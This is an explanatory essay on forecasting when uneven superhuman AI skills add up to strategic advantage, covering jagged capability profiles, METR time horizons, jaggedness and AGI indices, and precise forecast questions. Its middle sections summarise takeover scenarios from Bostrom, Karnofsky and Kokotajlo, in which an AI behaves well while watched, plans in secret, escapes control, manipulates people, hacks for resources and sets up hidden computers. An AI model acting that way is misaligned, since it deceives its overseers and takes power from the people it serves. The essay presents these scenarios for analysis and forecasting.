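# How to forecast when uneven superhuman AI skills add up to general strategic advantage

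## What a jagged capability profile is

A jagged capability profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human pattern. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have such profiles. They outperform nearly everyone at some tasks people find very hard, yet make mistakes on others that people hardly think of as requiring skill. Anyone forecasting how these systems will affect the balance of power between companies or states has to ask when a few exceptional skills add up to general strategic advantage, meaning the ability to outperform rivals across many kinds of contest, including ones nobody prepared the system for.

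Some vocabulary will help. A peak is a task or skill on which a system is far above the human comparison group, whichever group that is. A narrow superhuman skill is a stricter idea: performance above the best humans on one bounded kind of task. A pocket calculator has one, arithmetic. A model that drafts leases far better than the average office worker has a peak relative to office workers, but no narrow superhuman skill until it beats the best property lawyers. The floor is the level a system reaches on its weakest relevant skills, or the level it reaches every time rather than sometimes. The two meanings belong together, because a model that gets something right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday is, for most practical purposes, weak at it. (Google researchers built Humanity's First Exam, a November 2026 set of questions that people find easy, to measure floors of this sort.)

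### Jagged compared with whom?

People's abilities are uneven too, but skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones. Somebody who can do calculus, for example, can do long division. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that this often isn't true of AI systems. Mitchell cites researchers at Apple who added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic word problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were a bit small. Several models did dramatically worse. Those were older models, and that particular weakness matters less now, but we may still learn much less about a machine from a test score than we would about a person.

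The choice of comparison group can also greatly change how capable an AI system appears. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people fixing issues in their own organisation's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. The AI systems' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict but fell short of what the maintainers' times would predict. The same performance can therefore look strong compared with a capable contractor's but mediocre compared with a maintainer's. A forecast of advantage should compare the system with the rivals it would face, and in a serious contest those rivals usually know the setting well.

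### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged AGI"

The observation is older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to people because natural selection worked on them for so long, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not especially good at it. This mismatch is now called Moravec's paradox, and it means that how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

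In Moravec's version, the tasks people find easy are hard for machines, and vice versa. Language models have a less regular pattern of strengths and weaknesses. In 2023 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, and several co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in a paper on an experiment with management consultants. The frontier is the boundary between what AI can and cannot do, and it is jagged because tasks that look about equally difficult to a person can fall on either side of it. In an interview published by Sana Labs as *Ethan Mollick*, Mollick stressed that the boundary keeps moving. He and the interviewer discussed the well-known case of models that were good enough for gold at mathematics Olympiads but had only just become able to count the letter R in "strawberry".

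In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used "jagged intelligence" for the same oddity, citing models that solved complex mathematics but got wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. In April 2025 Mollick applied the word to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, Mollick suggested that two models of the time, o3 and Gemini 2.5, might count as "Jagged AGI", meaning that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often takes a human expert to find out where they fail. Jaggedness had been a reason to doubt that a system was general, but Mollick treated it as a property that a general system might have.

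### One profile, autumn 2026

Mathematics is the clearest peak at present. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and it carried a million-dollar prize (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than humans have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had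 confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the logic.

Alpöge spent months guiding Claude on the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, whereas most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) takes this contrast from reporting in *Quanta Magazine*. The October results are better evidence of what AI can do without help, while the Riemann proof is better evidence of how far its skill extends with an expert guiding it.

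An AI can be very weak at a skill closely related to one it excels at. Nobody has a readable version of the Riemann proof. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A person who finds a proof can normally explain it, so with people there was little reason to treat finding and explaining as separate skills. In this case, the AI is far better at finding a proof than at explaining it.

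Mathematics is also a field where a machine can check the answer. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) has the most vivid material on the rest of the profile. It describes several trials of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 around its launch in November.

In one trial, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. As far as Mollick could tell, no public instructions existed. Fable studied the software of the keyboard's two companion apps, learned how to light individual keys and detect movements of the knob and joystick, and wrote six games, including a safecracking game that the player controls with the knob. The result worked on the first try.

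Mollick next told Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning, before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick, who grades business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But the plan relied on infrastructure that did not yet exist, and Mollick stopped before launch, partly out of worry that customers would pay for a poor service. The trial therefore shows that Fable can plan a business, but not whether it can run one.

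The last of these trials is the most useful for understanding weaknesses. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a notoriously demanding literature course, with some 6,000 pages of reading, at the University of Michigan. Mollick asked for a version that would be fun and teach people about poetry. Fable built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, annotated the poems with Auden's published remarks, and had other AI agents criticise the prose and check the facts. Mollick cross-checked the work with other advanced models, found no major errors, and thought it would have taken people months.

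But the first version was an accurate, joyless fifteen-week course with tests. Told to make something beautiful, Fable produced a childish game about ringing bells. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, it wrote confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about the poem. Fable fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them itself. Mollick isn't sure whether this is a weakness of the AI, a difference in taste, or a failure to specify what he wanted.

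These are one enthusiast's trials, without a human control group or a scoring rule. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found them convincing but could not afford to repeat them. They are still useful because they suggest how good the model's weakest skills now are. Mollick thinks the jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The remaining faults are in taste and judgement, and they are harder to catch because the person checking must already have both.

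### Time horizons

A description like Mollick's cannot go on a graph. The measure that forecasters most often use instead is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues worked it out like this:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them. The tasks ran from picking out a certain kind of file by its name (three seconds) to jobs of many hours, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. The average time of the people who succeeded became the length of the task.
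2. They had each AI model attempt each task about eight times, and marked every attempt a success or a failure.
3. They fitted a curve for each model that shows its chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for o3 in 2025.

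The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long tasks take humans, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the common misreading that they measure how long a model can work unattended.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. In the formula, an 80% chance of success requires the bracket, multiplied by β, to equal the natural logarithm of 4, so with β at 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be 4 to 6 times shorter. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests this could be because a model has the same small chance of a fatal error in each minute's worth of human work. The success rate would then halve with each further h of task length, making the 80% horizon ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon.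 For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with a measured 15. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of under one minute.

Ord's model can't fully explain AI performance, though. If every task carried the same risk per minute, an AI model would complete each task near its horizon about half the time. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord allows for this in a footnote, which says that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. So the average hides a jagged profile even within software. Trying again helps with random slips, provided somebody can recognise a success, but it doesn't help with tasks that are beyond the model's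 abilities.

Outside software the spread is wider. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and warns that its own tasks are cleaner than real work. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this problem. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

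### Few peaks or weakest skill

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what follows from it. Some expect a few peaks to be enough for a large advantage. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) argued that the models available that September were already enough to transform large sections of the economy "when properly guided and harnessed". The argument depends heavily on that condition, because people have to supply the skills the models lack. A stronger version needs only one peak, AI research itself, because a system good enough at improving AI could in time repair its own weaknesses. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) sees no clear bottleneck but grants that one could still appear.

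Others expect the weakest necessary skill to limit progress. Mollick (2025) argues in *The Shape of AI* that a very capable system still cannot automate a whole workflow if it fails at one critical step, and that institutions, not the AI, control some critical steps, such as clinical trials. If so, an average score can be very misleading. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the group's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee.

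Mollick appears on both sides because whether peaks suffice depends on which skills the contest requires and whether people, or the system's other strengths, can substitute for the missing ones. A forecaster who expects the weakest skill to set the limit should predict long stretches in which gains at the peaks change little, and then perhaps a jump, rather than simply slower progress. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the single problem that holds a whole system back, and solving that problem can make many things possible at once.

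## Define the advantage to be forecast

Nobody can date the moment when "skills combine", because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether it had happened. With the Riemann proof, one person might say Claude's skills had already combined, since finding an argument and writing it in Lean are different skills. Another might say they hadn't, since Alpöge spent months supplying whatever was missing. Both have the facts right, but they disagree about how much human help the system is allowed, and neither has mentioned a rival yet.

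Wording like this can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Such machines could exist for years before employers used them everywhere, but 69 years seems too long to explain by slow adoption alone. Sarma and colleagues recommend separate forecasts for when a capability first exists, when organisations start using it, and when society measurably changes. For strategic advantage we need a somewhat different list, because advantage also depends on what rivals have.

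### A ladder of outcomes

| Outcome | What has to happen | Who would hold the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at one task | The system beats the best humans at one bounded kind of task | Whoever can use the system, and only at that task |
| Whole projects in one field | The system finishes projects in that field with no human help on any step | The company or agency that runs it, which can now multiply its staff |
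| Whole projects across fields | The same system does this in several unrelated fields, including some its developer never prepared it for | The developer, or all its customers if it sells access |
| Edge over rivals | The holder wins economic, military or political contests that it would otherwise have lost | A company or a state; the system itself only if it pursues goals of its own |
| Decisive strategic advantage | The holder's lead is large enough for complete world domination | A state, a company or the system |

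An edge in one kind of contest, such as hacking, is much less than general strategic advantage.

A better system is enough to reach any of the first three outcomes, but the last two also depend on everyone else. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that "running a successful company" is a capability, since success means having something competitors lack, and competitors could use the same AI. His co-author Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, agrees that the bar rises as everyone adopts AI, but points out that humans might end up as chief executives on paper only, because any firm that overruled its AI would lose. AI would then be superb at business without giving any firm an edge. So a forecast of advantage has to include a guess about exclusivity, meaning how far ahead the best system is and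 how long its owner keeps it from others.

The outcomes also may not arrive in the table's order. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or persuasion could come before general intelligence, however it is defined. For example, a state could gain a real edge from a system that is good at hacking but unable to manage a small shop.

### Bostrom's superpowers

The best-known argument that a single superhuman skill could lead to decisive strategic advantage, the last row of the table, comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which introduced the term. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as such an advantage depends on the era, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

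Bostrom describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group summary of the chapter, lists them:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
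- technology research, for building weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, for paying for the rest

An AI has a superpower in a skill only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation at that skill. A model that hacks better than any living hacker might therefore still lack the hacking superpower.

But the AI doesn't need to start with all six. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself and eventually does most of that work. It then uses its skill at AI research to develop whatever it lacks, such as social skills. Next it makes a long-term plan in secret, behaves well while people are watching, escapes their control if it needs to, and acts openly only at the end. If this is right, it is little reassurance that an AI is weak in some of the six.

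*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) breaks the present-day version of this view into separate claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. A forecaster can then doubt one claim without doubting the others. Someone who gives each claim a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together about a 22% chance.

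In a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. This is a good argument against the view that power rises smoothly with intelligence, but it is not very comforting. If brains grew for millions of years with little effect and then one species took over the planet, we can't infer much from a long quiet period about what comes next.

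*Superintelligence 7*, a discussion hosted by Grace (2014), estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal theirs. The exception was a change that was both fast and unexpected. If AI research suddenly became most of what matters in the economy, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

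Today, a company that spends $100 billion a year needs a hundredth of the multiplier that Christiano's hypothetical team needed. But an AI company can no longer surprise the world in quite the same way, because every major government is watching.

Joshua Fox, a participant in the discussion, offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas as precedents, since in each a few hundred men defeated an empire of millions. Others objected that the Spanish were helped by disease and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI scenario *AI 2027*, answered that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which it advised one side. An advantage that belonged to the AI could therefore look for a long time like one that belonged to a state, and a forecaster who waited for robots to fight humans would miss it.

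### Many copies or many services

Bostrom's AI is far better than people at something. In the 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI might not need that edge to defeat humanity. Training a large model takes vastly more computing than running one copy, so whoever trained the first human-level system could then use the same computers to run, by his estimate, several hundred million copies for a year.

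The number of copies is N = C / (rT), where C is the computing used in training, r is the computing one copy uses per second, and T is the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷. For example, if C is 10³⁰ operations and r is 10¹⁴ operations per second, N is roughly 300 million. Even if none of these copies were a genius, they could earn money, recruit human allies and set up computers somewhere people couldn't easily reach, much as a hostile country of that size might.

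The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation training takes. If a developer could train the same system with 10²⁶ operations, the formula would give about 30,000 copies, although the developer might well own more computers than it used for training.

Karnofsky's argument also depends on the AIs being "human-level", which means they have no disastrous weaknesses. Copies of a system with uneven skills would all share the same disastrous weaknesses. When Mollick's Fable produced confident misreadings of Auden, a million more copies might not have detected the errors. Adding copies helps most when the work can be divided into parts and somebody can tell a good result from a bad one. On Karnofsky's argument, then, AIs don't need superhuman skills to gain an advantage, but their weakest skills matter more.

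Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, by contrast, describes uneven superhuman skills without a single agent. Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each superhuman at a bounded job such as designing a circuit or translating a contract. He called this comprehensive AI services. Developing AI is also a set of jobs, so services could automate that too, including the creation of new services. Eventually the collection could do anything a superintelligence could, without any one system having long-term goals of its own. In this picture, a company or state that directs the services might hold a very large advantage, but the AI itself never would.

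Separate services may struggle to compete with one system that can handle the whole job, because someone has to fit the pieces together. So far, customers seem to prefer generalists such as Fable. But Fable had other agents check its poetry course, which is a little like Drexler's arrangement with a generalist in charge. It makes sense to base forecasts on the whole combination of systems a company can assemble, since one model may supply a skill that another lacks.

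### Capability and power

Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor think that all of this puts too much emphasis on the AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that better AI methods have an effect only once companies turn them into products and people reorganise their work around those products, and that each stage has its own speed limit. They divide "intelligence" into capability and power, and think that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

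Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give the most recent version in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They want researchers to ask how regulators could speed up clinical trials, for example, rather than treat the length of trials as fixed. So even on their view, these limits on the pace could weaken.

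The best reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals choosing software to detect sepsis, when the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI is adopted. In the group's scenario, the users that matter most are AI companies, governments and militaries. An AI company needs no regulator's approval to use its newest model for its own research. Cotra similarly told Narayanan that AI may take a very long time to replace the last worker, but that the first explosive or harmful use needs only one organisation.

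The two sides are partly forecasting different outcomes, and slow adoption could help whoever has an advantage. If most of the world takes twenty years to reorganise around AI and one army takes two, that army's advantage is larger than it would be if everyone adopted it quickly.

The reply has weak points, though. AI Futures cite $800 million of contracts between the US Defense Department and AI companies, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. These figures measure spending and use, and an organisation can spend heavily on AI and use it often without winning anything. They also expect a superintelligence to help cut red tape, but this assumes that capability can produce power, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

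Still, Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan also told Cotra that it would be very strong evidence against much of the slow view if AI companies were rapidly deferring to their own systems on matters like procurement and large sums of money. The objection should make forecast dates a lot later for contests that depend on hospitals, courts or factories, but much less so for hacking or AI research, where one organisation may control nearly every step.

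### Three questions with a date, a threshold and a judge

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) report that the two camps tried to find a disagreement about the next few years but failed because their expectations overlapped too much. For example, both camps agreed that in early 2029 AIs "will not be able to independently discover new science".

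A year later, it is hard to tell whether that forecast is on track. Most of OpenAI's October results in mathematics came from a single prompt, which sounds fairly independent. But people chose the problems, and perhaps mathematics doesn't count as science. Whatever happens, everyone who signed the statement could claim in 2029 to be right.

Precise questions also have drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting sites have to choose concrete criteria for AGI, which are usually easier to meet than the broad idea, and this probably makes the forecasts too early. Narayanan complains that yes-or-no questions are often too narrow to test a worldview. The sensible response is to ask several questions about different outcomes. The questions below don't include one on decisive strategic advantage, because whoever achieved it could also overrule the judge of the forecast.

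Whole projects in one field come first. A vague version would be "AI will do independent research by 2028." A believer could point to the October mathematics. A sceptic could point to CRUX, a series of open-ended tests from Kapoor and colleagues, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. A better version is:

> By 31 December 2028, will CRUX publish a test in which one AI system receives at least four unpublished research questions and a computing budget, gets no further human help, and, for at least half of the questions, writes a paper that most of the expert reviewers would accept?

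The reviewers decide the answer, and the question is void if CRUX runs no such test. CRUX's organisers lean towards the slow view, so a "yes" from them would be especially convincing. For a "no" to be equally convincing, they should publish the papers and the reviews.

For a company's edge over rivals, the vague version is "An AI company will dominate the economy by 2030." If every law firm in the country rents the same model, its developer may look dominant. But the law firms still compete with each other, and if several developers sell similar models, most of the benefit may go to clients. It would be clearer to ask whether an AI company can beat other firms at their own business:

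> In any financial year ending by 31 December 2030, will a company that got most of its 2026 revenue from its own AI models take in at least $5 billion in each of two industries where it sells something other than AI, software or advertising?

Medicines or insurance would count. Businesses the company bought would not, because a company with enough money can buy a drug maker even if its AI is bad at making drugs. The company's audited annual report settles the question. If the report doesn't separate the figures, an accountant the forecasters chose beforehand decides.

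The last question is about general advantage. "AI will be better at strategy than people by 2029" is hopeless as a forecast, since a believer could cite a win at one war game and a sceptic could say that the system had practised that game a million times. The rules therefore have to be a surprise:

> By 31 December 2029, will one AI system, without human help, beat most of the expert human teams in at least four of five contests (a negotiation, a cyber exercise, a trading simulation, a military war game and a mock election campaign)? The organisers reveal the rules only on the day, and the teams may use any publicly available AI.

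RAND would be a reasonable judge because it already runs similar exercises. In some of its 2024 exercises, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI. Somebody would have to persuade RAND to hold the tournament, and the question is void if it doesn't. Letting the human teams use public AI makes the test much harder for the AI system, but a real company or state would have those tools too. A system that beat only unassisted people would have shown superior skill, but not an advantage over any rival it is likely to meet.

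## Measure the profile of strengths and weaknesses

After writing down a precise question, a forecaster needs to know how good current systems are at the skills it involves. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), sets out the most explicit method so far. They choose a list of skills, compare the model with people on each one, put the results on a common scale and summarise them.

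### Which skills, and compared with whom

A forecaster could profile a model by its cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory. Psychologists' lists of these have about ten to twenty entries, few enough to fit on one chart. But nobody has established that a model that does well on a memory test will also do well at work that requires memory. Practical skills, such as coding and persuasion, are easier to connect with a contest, but the European Commission's catalogue lists about 14,000 of them, and there is no principled way to pick twenty. A third option is to look at what customers use AI for. Those records describe the past, though, and people probably don't use AI much for things it does badly.

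To forecast advantage, it seems best to measure practical skills, starting with a particular contest and identifying the skills needed to win it. For instance, to judge whether an AI company could sell $5 billion of medicines a year, we would want to know how good its models are at finding drug targets, designing trials, dealing with regulators and selling to hospitals. We might, however, leave out important skills that nobody has a test for.

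The UK AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which summarises its 2025 report, is a useful check because it starts from weaknesses. The institute asked experts what still stopped AI from automating most mental work. Their answers included tasks whose results are hard to check, messy environments, learning on the job and original insight. OpenAI's mathematical work in October has made the worry about original insight look dated, at least in mathematics, but few standard tests cover the other three well.

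The next choice is the human comparison group, which could be ordinary adults or experts. Morris and colleagues use the average of a group, since no single person is equally good at everything. They count a model as "smooth" if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, even if it is much better or worse than people overall. They also compare the model with people working without tools, although real rivals would have them.

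### The jaggedness index

Scores on different tests come in different units, so Morris and colleagues convert each one into a distance from the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score on a test, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much those scores vary. A z of +2 means the model scored two standard deviations above the average person in the group.

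Some AI scores are so far above the human range that they would swamp everything else. The method therefore clips z at a limit C, for example 3:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

Anything above +3 becomes +3, and anything below −3 becomes −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N skills:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

where z̄′ is their average. J is zero if the model is equally far above or below people at everything.

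The paper's example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a fifteen-question mathematics contest for strong American school students, who averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. People averaged 64.2% on it, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| Model | Mathematics | z | Visual reasoning | z | Average z | J |
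|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics calculation is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. With only two skills, J is half the difference between their scores, which is half of 3.01, or about 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, it is half of 1.82, or 0.91. The newer model is better at both tests, and it is less jagged because it improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

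### Why the index can mislead

Two tests prove very little about a model that people use for thousands of things. Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration, but the method also has problems that more tests would not fix.

The example compares the models with two different human groups. The mathematics average comes from students who qualified through an earlier contest, while the puzzle average comes from the general public. Most adults would get almost nothing right on AIME, so if we compared the models with the general public in mathematics too, both models would almost certainly reach the ceiling of 3 there. J would then be about 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, making both look at least a third more jagged even though neither model has changed.

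A worse problem is that clipping can make J fall while the gap between skills grows. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and exactly average at visual puzzles. Clipping reduces the 4 to 3, so J is 1.5. The model's successor is 10 above in mathematics and 1 above at puzzles. The gap has grown from 4 to 9, but the clipped scores are 3 and 1, so J falls to 1.0. J keeps falling as more scores reach the ceiling, so a forecaster who relied on it would conclude that AI was becoming more like us even as its strongest skills moved further from ours.

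A ceiling of three standard deviations corresponds to roughly the best person in 700. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis gets the same mark as a very good undergraduate, which is a serious defect for forecasting what superhuman skill can do.

The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score counts as only 2.50 standard deviations on AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, so any model that gets everything right on both has an index of 0.47, however capable it is. Some of the fall in the index between the two Gemini models may therefore reflect tests that have become too easy.

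Morris and colleagues know their ceiling is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to a meaningful human level, such as the 99.9th percentile, or replacing the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, which extreme values affect less. Neither change would help much here, because the extreme values are often what matter in a forecast of strategic advantage. It is better to keep the unclipped scores, add harder tests as systems approach the maximum score on the old ones, and look at the whole profile. If J falls, the profile will at least show whether the weak skills improved or the strong ones reached the maximum score on their tests.

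### Is a rising floor a warning sign?

It matters which of these happened, because Morris and colleagues claim that a rising floor is a leading sign of risk. They think general competence makes it easier for dangerous specialised skills to develop. They also argue that a complicated attack, such as one with a biological weapon, requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a model with a low floor may be unable to carry one out.

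The second reason is plausible, and it is close to the view that the weakest skill sets the limit. The first is a conjecture, and the paper offers no data for it. Pocket calculators became superhuman at arithmetic without any general competence. Language models may be different, since they learn many skills from the same training, but someone would have to show that the floor rises before new peaks appear.

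The paper also says that highly jagged systems might transform parts of society long before their floor reaches human level, and that anyone who tracks only the floor could miss a sudden peak. I think this is the more useful warning for a forecaster. A rising floor is a reason to expect that existing peaks will become easier to use together, but a dangerous new peak could still appear while the floor is steady.

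### The ten-domain AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures models against the abilities of a well-educated adult. It uses ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
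| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

This is much better than the jaggedness index for finding weaknesses. For example, GPT-5 had nearly all the general knowledge of an educated adult but could not keep new memories after a conversation ended. But it can't show superhuman strengths, because no domain can earn more than 10%. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher there.

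The total score also has problems. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up domain scores lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that memory and speed deserve equal weight and points out that the method tests each system only once. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the objection to totals. They say a model that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

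Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A model that can't form memories may reread a huge transcript, and one that misremembers facts may look them up. They think these workarounds create an illusion of generality, partly because rereading becomes impractical when a job takes weeks. For a forecast of advantage, though, it doesn't matter whether a company's AI remembers its customers or looks them up, as long as it does so quickly and correctly. It makes sense to test the model with and without its tools to see how much it depends on the workaround, and to test it on a longer project to see where the workaround fails.

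The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so these totals are a poor guide to current systems.

### Scales that don't depend on the test

A model's average score depends on the questions as much as on the model. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects by rating how demanding each question is. They wrote 18 scales, running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is.

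For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks in this way, and on a sample of them its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

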